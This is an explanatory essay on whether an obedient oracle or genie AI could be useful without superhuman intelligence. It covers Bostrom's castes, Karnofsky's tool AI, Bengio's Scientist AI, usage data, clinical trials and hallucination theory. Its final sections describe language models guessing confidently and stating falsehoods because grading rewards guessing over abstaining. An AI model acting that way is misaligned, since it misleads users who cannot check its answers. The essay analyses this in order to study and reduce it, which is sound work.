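# Does a machine that only obeys commands and answers questions need superhuman intelligence?

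## What is meant by an obedient question-answering machine, and by superhuman intelligence?

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies now build systems that plan and act. People who worry about where this leads have repeatedly proposed a different kind of machine, one that pursues no aims of its own and only answers questions or carries out orders. Some supporters also claim that such a machine could be very useful without exceeding human intelligence in every area. The proposal is older than today's chatbots. Its supporters and critics have used the same few terms to mean different things, which accounts for part of their disagreement.

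### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual terms for such machines come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists four. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool differs from the others mainly in having no goals to direct it. The obedient question-answering machine is an oracle when it answers questions and a genie when it carries out commands.

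The castes describe how a system works with people, and a system of any ability can belong to one. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as an oracle, superintelligent within its narrow field, and Grace points out that an AI that worked in an office and never took over the world would be a sovereign. A member of the reading group classed search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Bostrom thinks the difference between a genie and a sovereign is slight, and that each caste could more or less imitate the others. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, classifies oracles as a subtype of genies, presumably because answering a question is one task that someone might order.

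Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition does not specify how intelligent the machine is, whereas LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* describes a "super-intelligent system" for answering questions only. The LessWrong wording makes an oracle superhuman by definition, so the 2012 wording is better for asking whether it needs to be. The 2012 wording also does not specify whether the machine has goals. In Bostrom's scheme, an oracle may be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

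In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a system that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on the system's intelligence, how strongly goals direct it, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

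Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the most exact account of a tool in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one; the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He then compares a tool with an agent. Both first calculate, from a fixed data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well on P, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky kept tools apart from oracles because the oracles he had read about were agents that were either held captive by people or given a carefully designed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes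 that the system tries to maximise) that made them "wish" to answer helpfully.

Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, drew a similar distinction between question-answering systems with goals and those without. LessWrong lists three kinds without goals: advisors, which work out what people ought to do; question-answerers, which gather data and compute the answer to a particular question; and predictors, which take data and return a probability distribution over possible future data. Today's language models start out close to predictors, because the first stage of their training teaches them to predict how a text continues.

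The word "oracle" has another meaning in computability and complexity theory, where it is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given decision problem or computes a given function, even one that no computer program could compute. Theorists assume the box is right and do not ask how it works. An Oracle AI, by contrast, is a physical machine that has to find its answers with finite time and data, and its answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

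Bostrom was the first to suggest the name "Oracle AI". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the essay "Dreams of Friendliness" that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky apparently introduced the idea of a "tool mode" in July 2011, in a discussion of an exchange with Jaan Tallinn that May. In May 2012 he proposed the tool as a safer default for advanced AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the institute. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published their study of how to control a question-answering machine that June, and Bostrom's four castes followed in 2014. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in machine learning, and a dozen co-authors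 revived the idea of such a machine as "Scientist AI". This system has no agency. It combines a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that answers questions.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom

Superhuman general intelligence, or superintelligence, is ability far above that of the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Narrow superhuman ability exceeds that of the best humans in one or a few fields. Wilks (2019), in a lecture on Bostrom's book, explains that the definition of superintelligence has to mention many fields because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and nobody considers a fast calculator intelligent.

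Researchers define superhuman intelligence differently. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, counts a system as superhuman at a task when it outperforms every human, and as a superintelligence when it does so over a wide range of tasks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can.) A later paper from the same company, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

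They also mention a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, somewhere between their two main categories. A question-answering machine of this kind is hard to classify, because its answers would be no better than a good cardiologist's on hearts or a good tax lawyer's on tax, yet no living person could match its range. It falls short of superhuman general intelligence by the definition at the start of this passage, and it is probably the most capable machine that someone could have in mind when claiming that an oracle need not be superhuman.

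### Breadth, level and autonomy

The phrase "exceeds human intelligence" mixes how many kinds of task a machine can do with how well it does them. People who fear such machines are usually also thinking of how far they act on their own. Morris and colleagues give each of these three properties its own scale.

Their scale of performance runs from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better) through "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" to "superhuman". The three middle levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. They classify breadth only as narrow or general. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so one that beats every human at some tasks can still rank as competent. An obedient machine that is "not superhuman across the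 board" may therefore be superhuman at many tasks.

Autonomy has six levels, which depend on the person's role. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1, "AI as a tool", the person controls the whole task and hands routine parts to the AI. At level 2, the AI is a "consultant" that does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it. At level 3, the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4, the AI drives the interaction while a person guides it, and at level 5, "AI as an agent", it is fully autonomous. Karnofsky uses "tool" and "agent" differently, to distinguish programs by what they do with the results of their calculations rather than by who is in charge of the work.

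*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the scheme's two-valued scale of breadth and propose five degrees instead. Morris and colleagues offer no set of tasks for measuring generality and decline to say what share of them a system would have to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. Any placement of a real system, including those below, is therefore approximate.

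| System | Breadth | Level of ability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | One task, arithmetic | Above every human | Very low: a person enters each sum |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | One task, from a protein's amino-acid sequence to its three-dimensional shape | Superhuman | Low: it returns a structure for a sequence |
| Chatbot without tools (it cannot search the web or run programs) | General: most subjects that people write about | Uneven: "emerging" overall in 2023, above humans in many respects by 2026 | Low, about level 2: it replies when a person writes |
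| Coding agent | Mainly software, on the basis of a general model | Uneven, and high in programming | High, about level 4: it carries out long chains of steps towards a task that a person sets |

Some of these placements differ from those of Morris and colleagues. They class the calculator as "No AI" because of how it works, but on performance alone it belongs at the top, where Bostrom put it. They rate AlphaFold superhuman, as the table does, but their examples for autonomy put the use of AI in scientific discovery, including protein folding, at level 4. That level may suit a research programme built around such a system, but not the predictor itself, which computes a shape and stops. Their example of AI in programming, a model that generates code on request, is at level 2. Today's coding agents are well past that level. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a software project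 of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

The first two rows combine the highest level of ability with almost no autonomy, so high ability does not guarantee autonomy. A chatbot and a coding agent may run on the same model. Much of the difference between them then lies in the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that controls when to call it, which tools to run and what to release. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a developer can choose separately from capability. Morris and colleagues would partly agree, since they hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without forcing anyone to use them. No row combines general breadth with superhuman ability throughout. Morris and colleagues left that cell of their chart empty, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still judged that existing models,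 though superhuman in many respects, were not yet general enough even for human-level AGI.

None of the three scales measures whether a system has goals. Grace separates goal-directedness from human oversight, and imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without trying to bring about any particular outcome. It would have considerable autonomy but hardly any goals. An agent in a sealed room that could only answer questions would still have goals despite its very limited autonomy, so a developer who restricts a machine's autonomy has not shown that it has no goals.

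### Three theses in one claim

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that an obedient machine could do its work without superhuman intelligence comes apart into three theses:

1. Answers from a machine below the superhuman level are worth having.
2. Such a machine could answer any question.
3. It could do so without goals of its own.

A machine can have a high level of ability in a very narrow area. People bought calculators and route planners because the answers were worth the price, even though neither product could answer questions about contract law.

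The second thesis adds breadth, and its truth depends on what "any question" means. It may mean any question that a person can put in ordinary language, answered about as well as a competent human would answer it. This requires range, and perhaps a great deal of understanding, if making sense of ordinary language is AI-complete, meaning that a system able to do it could do most of what AI research aims at. Or it may mean any question that has an answer, including those no living expert can answer, in which case level of ability matters at least as much as range. Accepting the thesis on the modest reading is not yet a reason to accept it on the ambitious one.

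The third thesis concerns what goes on inside the machine. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection, that finding answers requires goals, applies only to this thesis. Even if he is right, a modest machine's answers may be just as useful. Karnofsky and Bengio defend the thesis, and they could be right even if the second thesis is false, because a machine without goals may be unable to answer every question. The third thesis might also hold for route planning but fail for open scientific questions, so evidence from one kind of question does not necessarily apply to another. For a genie, the thesis has to refer to carrying out commands instead of answering questions, which makes it harder to defend because carrying out a command usually requires the machine to act.

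## How useful are answers from a machine that is not superhuman?

People have used machines below the superhuman level for decades, so the thesis that their answers are worth having is the easiest of the three to test. The value of these answers depends on how often they are right, how much harm a mistake does, and how easily the user can catch one.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose that someone asks a machine which tax form to file. Let B be the benefit of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong answer that the user fails to notice, c the cost of checking, and p the probability that the machine is right. A user who acts on the answer without checking gains B with probability p and loses L otherwise, so on average the answer is worth

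pB − (1 − p)L.

A user who can check perfectly pays c every time, keeps the right answers and discards the wrong ones. The answer is then worth

pB − c.

Having no machine, and so no answer, is worth zero. An unchecked answer is better than none when p is greater than L/(B + L), and a checked answer is better than none when p is greater than c/B. Checking is better than not checking when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss it prevents.

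The table gives both values for a machine that is right only 60% of the time, when a right answer is worth $100.

| Loss from an unnoticed mistake (L) | Cost of checking (c) | Value unchecked | Value checked | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $52 | $50 | Use without checking |
| $50 | $10 | $40 | $50 | Check |
| $200 | $10 | −$20 | $50 | Check |
| $200 | $70 | −$20 | −$10 | Do without the machine |

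A machine that is wrong two times in five is still worth having in three of the table's four rows. Using its answers unchecked loses money on average if a mistake costs more than $150, and checking them all loses money if each check costs more than $60.

When mistakes are very expensive, a cheap check is worth more than a large gain in accuracy. If an unnoticed mistake costs $10,000, a machine that is right 90% of the time loses its user an average of $910 per unchecked answer, and it would have to be right more than 99% of the time to break even. With a $10 check, even the machine that is right 60% of the time is still worth $50 per answer. This assumes the check catches every mistake, which real checks don't. A check that catches only three out of four mistakes lowers the value in the table's third row from $50 to $30, and at $10,000 per mistake it would leave the user far worse off than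 having no machine.

Zero is also a low standard, since most people have some other way to get an answer. Suppose the user could find the right form alone in $45 worth of time. With the 60% machine, the user spends $10 on checking and, two times in five, still has to do the $45 search. The average cost is $10 + 0.4 × $45 = $28, a saving of $17. In general, the machine saves effort whenever checking costs less than p times the cost of finding the answer unaided. The benefit B doesn't affect this comparison, because the user ends up with the right answer either way. A machine can be much less reliable than a patient user and still be worth consulting if its answers are much easier to check than to find. A forgotten film title and the cause of an error message are easier to check than to find. But a legal opinion can take a second lawyer as long to check as the first one took to write, and some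 answers are too hard for anyone to check.

A single value of p can be misleading, since a machine may be nearly always right about cooking times and often wrong about case law. A user who knows which subjects it is unreliable on can check only those answers, and a machine that declines to answer when its confidence is low leaves the user fewer unreliable answers to identify.

Neither formula contains a term for how the machine compares with people. Superhuman ability would raise p, and it would let the machine answer questions for which B is very large because nobody can answer them now. But a machine doesn't need either advantage to be worth using on questions that a competent person could answer with enough time.

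### Calculators, maps and proteins

Narrow tools are the clearest examples of machines that give useful answers without general intelligence. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example, is useful because it is usually right, a bad route wastes only a few minutes, and a driver who knows the area can quickly tell whether the route is sensible.

Computer algebra systems, which manipulate mathematical expressions, solve equations and compute integrals, are a purer case of machines that only answer questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) calls them primitive "domain-specific oracles", meaning that they answer questions only within one field. Physicists were early users. Martinus Veltman's program *Schoonschip* performed calculations that led to the theory uniting electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. Later systems do computations that nobody could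 do by hand.

Some mathematical answers are also unusually easy to check. Finding the integral of a complicated function can take hours by hand, but anyone who knows the rules can differentiate the result and see whether the original function comes back. Other mathematical answers take a lot of work to check. Sarma and Hay want to connect computer algebra, which has known design flaws, to theorem provers, programs that verify every step of an argument from stated axioms. They concede that writing a proof in that form is often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. So c in the calculation can vary enormously between two answers from the same program.

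AlphaFold answers the question of what structure a protein has, which used to take months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports its results in a blind contest on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so biologists can see which regions to distrust.

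A calculator and AlphaFold support the thesis only in part, because much of their value comes from being superhuman at their own tasks. They show that a machine can be very useful without general intelligence, but not whether a general machine at or below the human level would be useful too.

The question-answering systems of the 2010s are closer to that case. Sarma and Hay discuss IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the information panels in search engines, and Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers from a large curated database. They considered all three useful for everyday tasks such as planning an outing or looking up a fact. Apart from Watson's skill at one quiz, these systems were clearly not experts, but they were quick and cheap, and a mistake about a restaurant's opening hours did little harm. Sarma and Hay doubted that the systems would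 stay useful in the same way for many years. They were largely right, since general chatbots now do much of that work.

### What people ask chatbots

ChatGPT provides the largest body of evidence about a general question-answering machine. In July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, around 10% of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026.

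In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied what users wanted from ChatGPT. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer plans and had a language model classify it, so that no researcher read anyone's messages. They classed 49% of messages as "asking", which meant seeking information or clarification to help with a decision. Another 40% were "doing", which meant wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. The remaining 11% were "expressing", in which the user shared a view or feeling and wanted neither information nor a task done.

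Doing was more common at work, where it made up 56% of messages, and nearly three-quarters of those were requests for writing. The difference persisted in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere, and that asking remained the largest category outside work.

The division between asking and doing differs from the one between an Oracle and an agent, because most "doing" requests in the 2025 data were for text. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. A machine that improves a letter only displays the result, and the user still decides whether to send it. A machine whose only output is text could therefore handle nearly all the asking and much of the doing.

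OpenAI has since published figures for topics, based on a million messages a month. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, was the largest topic in September 2026 at 28.1% of messages. Writing followed at 21.4% and seeking information at 20.2%. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages, down from 51.6%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Household questions seem to suit an imperfect machine well, because many have low stakes and the user soon finds out whether the recipe or repair worked. Questions about health and money are an exception.

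These shares are approximate. The 2025 paper put seeking information at 24% of use by mid-2025, but the newer series puts it at 18.3% for June 2025, even though both used the same classifier instructions. Both cover only individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* says that leaving out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, probably understates business and technical use.

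People evidently think the answers are worth having. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Continued use is better evidence than a first visit because users have had time to be disappointed, though the sample left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Plus plan costs $20 a month, so a subscriber breaks even if they get 40 answers a month worth 50 cents each.

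Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) used choice experiments to estimate how much people valued generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They estimated that the consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay, was at least $97 billion in the United States in 2024. Superhuman ability cannot explain that value, because the chatbots of 2024 were well short of it in most subjects. Use in late 2026 is weaker evidence that a machine can be useful without being superhuman, because current models exceed people in many respects.

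But these measures of use do not establish that users benefit, because they all depend on what users believe about the answers, and the loss L comes from mistakes that users have not noticed. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may send more messages, renew the subscription and rate the answer highly. Chatterji and colleagues found that asking messages received better ratings than doing messages, both from users and from a program that estimated satisfaction. Those ratings have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, since a user can read through a redrafted letter but often asks a question because they do not know the answer.

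ChatGPT is also no longer only a question-answering machine. Many of its answers now draw on web pages it has just looked up, so part of their value comes from searches that a strict Oracle could not make. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports the company's claim that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, though OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

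ChatGPT's newer agents, called dots, run without waiting for a prompt, browse websites, sign in to accounts, and can pay for things once the user confirms. The figures for weekly users and subscribers do not separate people who want answers from people who want errands done, so the 2025 message data are a better guide to the value of answers alone than the larger numbers OpenAI has announced since.

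### Trials with and without the machine

Controlled trials come closer to measuring benefit, because they compare people who have the machine with similar people who do not. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 practising doctors five written cases that required decisions about patient care. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, along with their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Experts scored the responses against a marking scheme.

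The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which would matter in a busy clinic. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Morris and colleagues rated chatbots of that generation as only "emerging" overall, so a model far from superhuman general ability improved trained professionals' work, at least on written cases.

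The gain does not appear in every medical task. In an earlier trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it did not make full use of it.

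The loss was much greater among the general public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever method they would normally use at home.

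When the researchers gave the full description directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts help to explain the gap, since participants often left out important symptoms and did not always include the right condition in their final answer when a model mentioned it.

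In the calculation, p should therefore be read as the probability that the person who asks ends up with the right answer. This depends on the person putting the question well and recognising a good reply, as well as on the machine's accuracy. In Bean's trial, the figure was about 95% for the machine but about 35% for the people using it, or some 36% of the machine's rate. If that ratio had stayed the same, a machine that was never wrong would have raised the participants' result by less than two percentage points.

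This calculation is rough, because participants had some knowledge of their own and a better model might lose less by asking the right follow-up questions. All three models are also old by 2026 standards. Still, a lack of medical knowledge in the models is unlikely to explain the result. The participants needed a machine that was better at drawing out the facts, which any competent nurse can do.

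In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of practical biology tasks, either with language models or with the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed the whole set. 5.2% did so with the models and 6.6% without them, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers later pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, a substantial harm, to 2.62 times, a large gain.

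The null result is weak evidence about whether the models' answers were correct, since a person can read accurate instructions and still lack the skill to carry them out. It also does not show that the answers were useless. The comparison group could search online, so the trial measured only what the models added to ordinary search, and so few people finished in either group that it could have detected only a very large effect.

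## What must a machine be able to do to answer questions put in ordinary language?

In the British medical trial, people did badly with chatbots that could name the right condition, so answering a person's question takes more than having the relevant facts. To see what else it takes, suppose someone types "Can I still catch the last train to Leeds tonight?"

### What the train question demands

The question leaves out much of what the machine needs. It doesn't give the asker's location or the time, although "still" suggests that it is already late. "Tonight" may include a train at ten past midnight, which by the calendar leaves tomorrow. "Leeds" is almost certainly the city in Yorkshire, though there is also a village called Leeds in Kent. The asker's purpose matters too, because a late coach would help someone who wants to get home but not someone who has arranged to meet a friend on the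 train. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a person asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, a mistake that nobody could find by reading only the question and the reply.

The machine also needs current knowledge of the world. Some of this is in the timetable, and the rest is ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that a person with two suitcases walks slowly. A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, so it may have last year's timetable but cannot have this evening's cancellations. Either someone supplies the live information or the machine looks it up. Whether looking things up makes it an agent is a separate question.

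The machine has to infer an answer from these facts. If the last train leaves at 23:05, the time is 22:40 and the station is a 15-minute walk away, the asker can be there by 22:55, with ten minutes to spare. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the facts that matter is harder. If the 23:05 does not run on Saturdays and today is Saturday, the calculation is irrelevant.

Several replies would now be true, including "Yes", "The last train leaves at 23:05" and "Some people in your position could". The most useful is probably "Yes, if you leave within ten minutes", because it tells the asker what to do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues more generally that an oracle for open-ended questions would need a way to rank truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are.

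The machine cannot be certain of its "yes", since the asker may take a wrong turning. Its stated confidence should therefore be calibrated, which means it should match how often the machine is right. The statistician A. P. Dawid defined calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecaster gives a chance t of rain, for every probability t. Likewise, if the machine tells many people that they have an 80% chance of catching their train, about 80% of them should catch it, so one missed train does not show that the figure was wrong.

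When the machine isn't confident enough in its answer, it should abstain and send the asker to the departure board. The confidence it needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, and missing the last train is worse than missing a bus at noon.

The machine also has to recognize when it lacks information it needs. It might claim to be right about 80% of the time, and be right that often over thousands of travel questions, yet still answer confidently on the night of a strike it has no information about. When information is missing, the best response is often to ask for it, such as by asking which station the person is leaving from.

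### Is answering any question AI-complete?

Some AI researchers have long suspected that doing all this for any question is AI-complete, meaning that a machine that could do it could also solve the other major open problems in AI. *Thinking inside the box* credits the term to Fanya Montalvo, citing a 1988 paper by John Mallery.

Montalvo modelled the term "AI-complete" on NP-completeness, from the theory of computation. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Mathematicians prove this by translating one problem into another. Nobody has proved anything similar for AI, so calling a task AI-complete is only a judgement about how hard it is. Such judgements have been unreliable. Researchers used to call computer vision AI-complete, but later systems became good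 at recognising images without becoming good at much else.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom introduced the term "AI-complete" into the discussion of Oracles in 2012. In 2014 Bostrom stated that building an oracle with a "fully domain-general ability to answer natural language questions" is an AI-complete problem. He included oracles that answer only yes or no, presumably because they still have to understand the question and find the answer. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises his conclusion, anyone who could make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI.

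People can put almost any intellectual problem as a question, such as "Why does this program crash?" or "How should we design this bridge?", so a machine that answers all such questions correctly has solved the problems behind them. Even a modest question like the one about the train requires broad knowledge of ordinary life, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might affect the answer. A strike, a sprained ankle or a football crowd could each change it.

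Both arguments apply only when questions are unrestricted. They don't apply to the computer algebra systems that Sarma and Hay call domain-specific oracles, because users of those systems ask only about mathematics and write in a formal notation. They also don't apply to a railway's journey planner, which provides boxes for the origin, destination and time. The traveller does the interpreting, allows for the walk to the station, and decides what to do if there is no train.

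Language models have no such restrictions, so they are the natural test. By 2023 chatbots could respond in ordinary language to questions on almost any subject, and they usually interpreted the questions correctly. Yet Morris and colleagues rated them only "emerging" overall, about the level of an unskilled person. Some models still made simple mistakes two years later. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3. Other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before it replies, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

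This record refutes a weak version of the argument, that a machine would need general intelligence just to respond sensibly to questions about anything. Answering them well proved much harder. The record does not refute Bostrom's version, because he was writing about a fully general ability, which models that miscounted letters did not have.

However, if every chatbot failure counts as proof that the chatbot did not really answer well, no observation could count against the argument. A fair counterexample would be a machine that answered as well as competent people on every subject but could not write software or plan a project. Nobody has built one. Instead, models' answers and other abilities have improved together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500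 questions written to be hard for AI. Over the same period, the models became much better at programming. We would expect this if the argument were right, but it is weak support because companies train the same models for both purposes.

### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

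*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model gives 23:30 for a train that leaves at 23:05. A faithfulness error conflicts with what the user supplied, as when the user pastes in a timetable that lists the train at 23:05 and the model still answers 23:30.

The explanation that Kalai and colleagues offer starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing valid statements with recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can sit this test by a simple rule: a statement counts as valid if the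 model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in recognising) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from adding the two ways to fail the test. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fifth of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a fifth of its output. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid statements. In a calibrated model, about a fifth of the output then lies below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the total output, so when errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that fifth consists of errors too. In total, about two-fifths of the model's output is false, which is twice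 its error rate on the test.

Errors far outnumber valid statements about birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The discrepancy δ between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text is usually small after pretraining. If that total were too high or too low, scaling the probabilities would improve the model's training score, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate the training text very poorly.

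Falsehoods are therefore most common where valid statements are hardest to recognise, especially for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A birthday is one example, and a train's departure time is nearly as arbitrary. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many texts, but they do badly on a date that appears once, say in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Their estimate is based on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen once in a sample to judge how much the sample has missed.

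These proofs concern agreement with the training text more than truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala is a statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper assumes error-free training text, but real text contains many errors, so actual error rates may be higher than the theorem's minimum.

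The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable for every machine. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial exception that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is perfectly reliable, but too narrow to help with the train.

After pretraining, developers train a model further, often to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess confidently because of how the field grades them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for answering "I don't know".

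Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Both are sure of 60 answers and right about them. On the other 40, a guess is right a quarter of the time. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60. The one that guesses scores 70 and ranks higher, although it has made 30 false statements.

This shows that guessing improves scores under such grading, but not how much of the problem the grading causes. Some evidence suggests that later training can do harm. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Other errors have little to do with guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that models repeat common human misconceptions, and a model may be highly confident in them.

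### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would set the target at two-thirds.) An answer that has probability p of being right then scores, on average,

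p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75.

| Probability of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score with t = 0.75 | Best course with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

In the 100-question example, the cautious model would still score 60, while the guesser would fall to 70 − 90 = −20.

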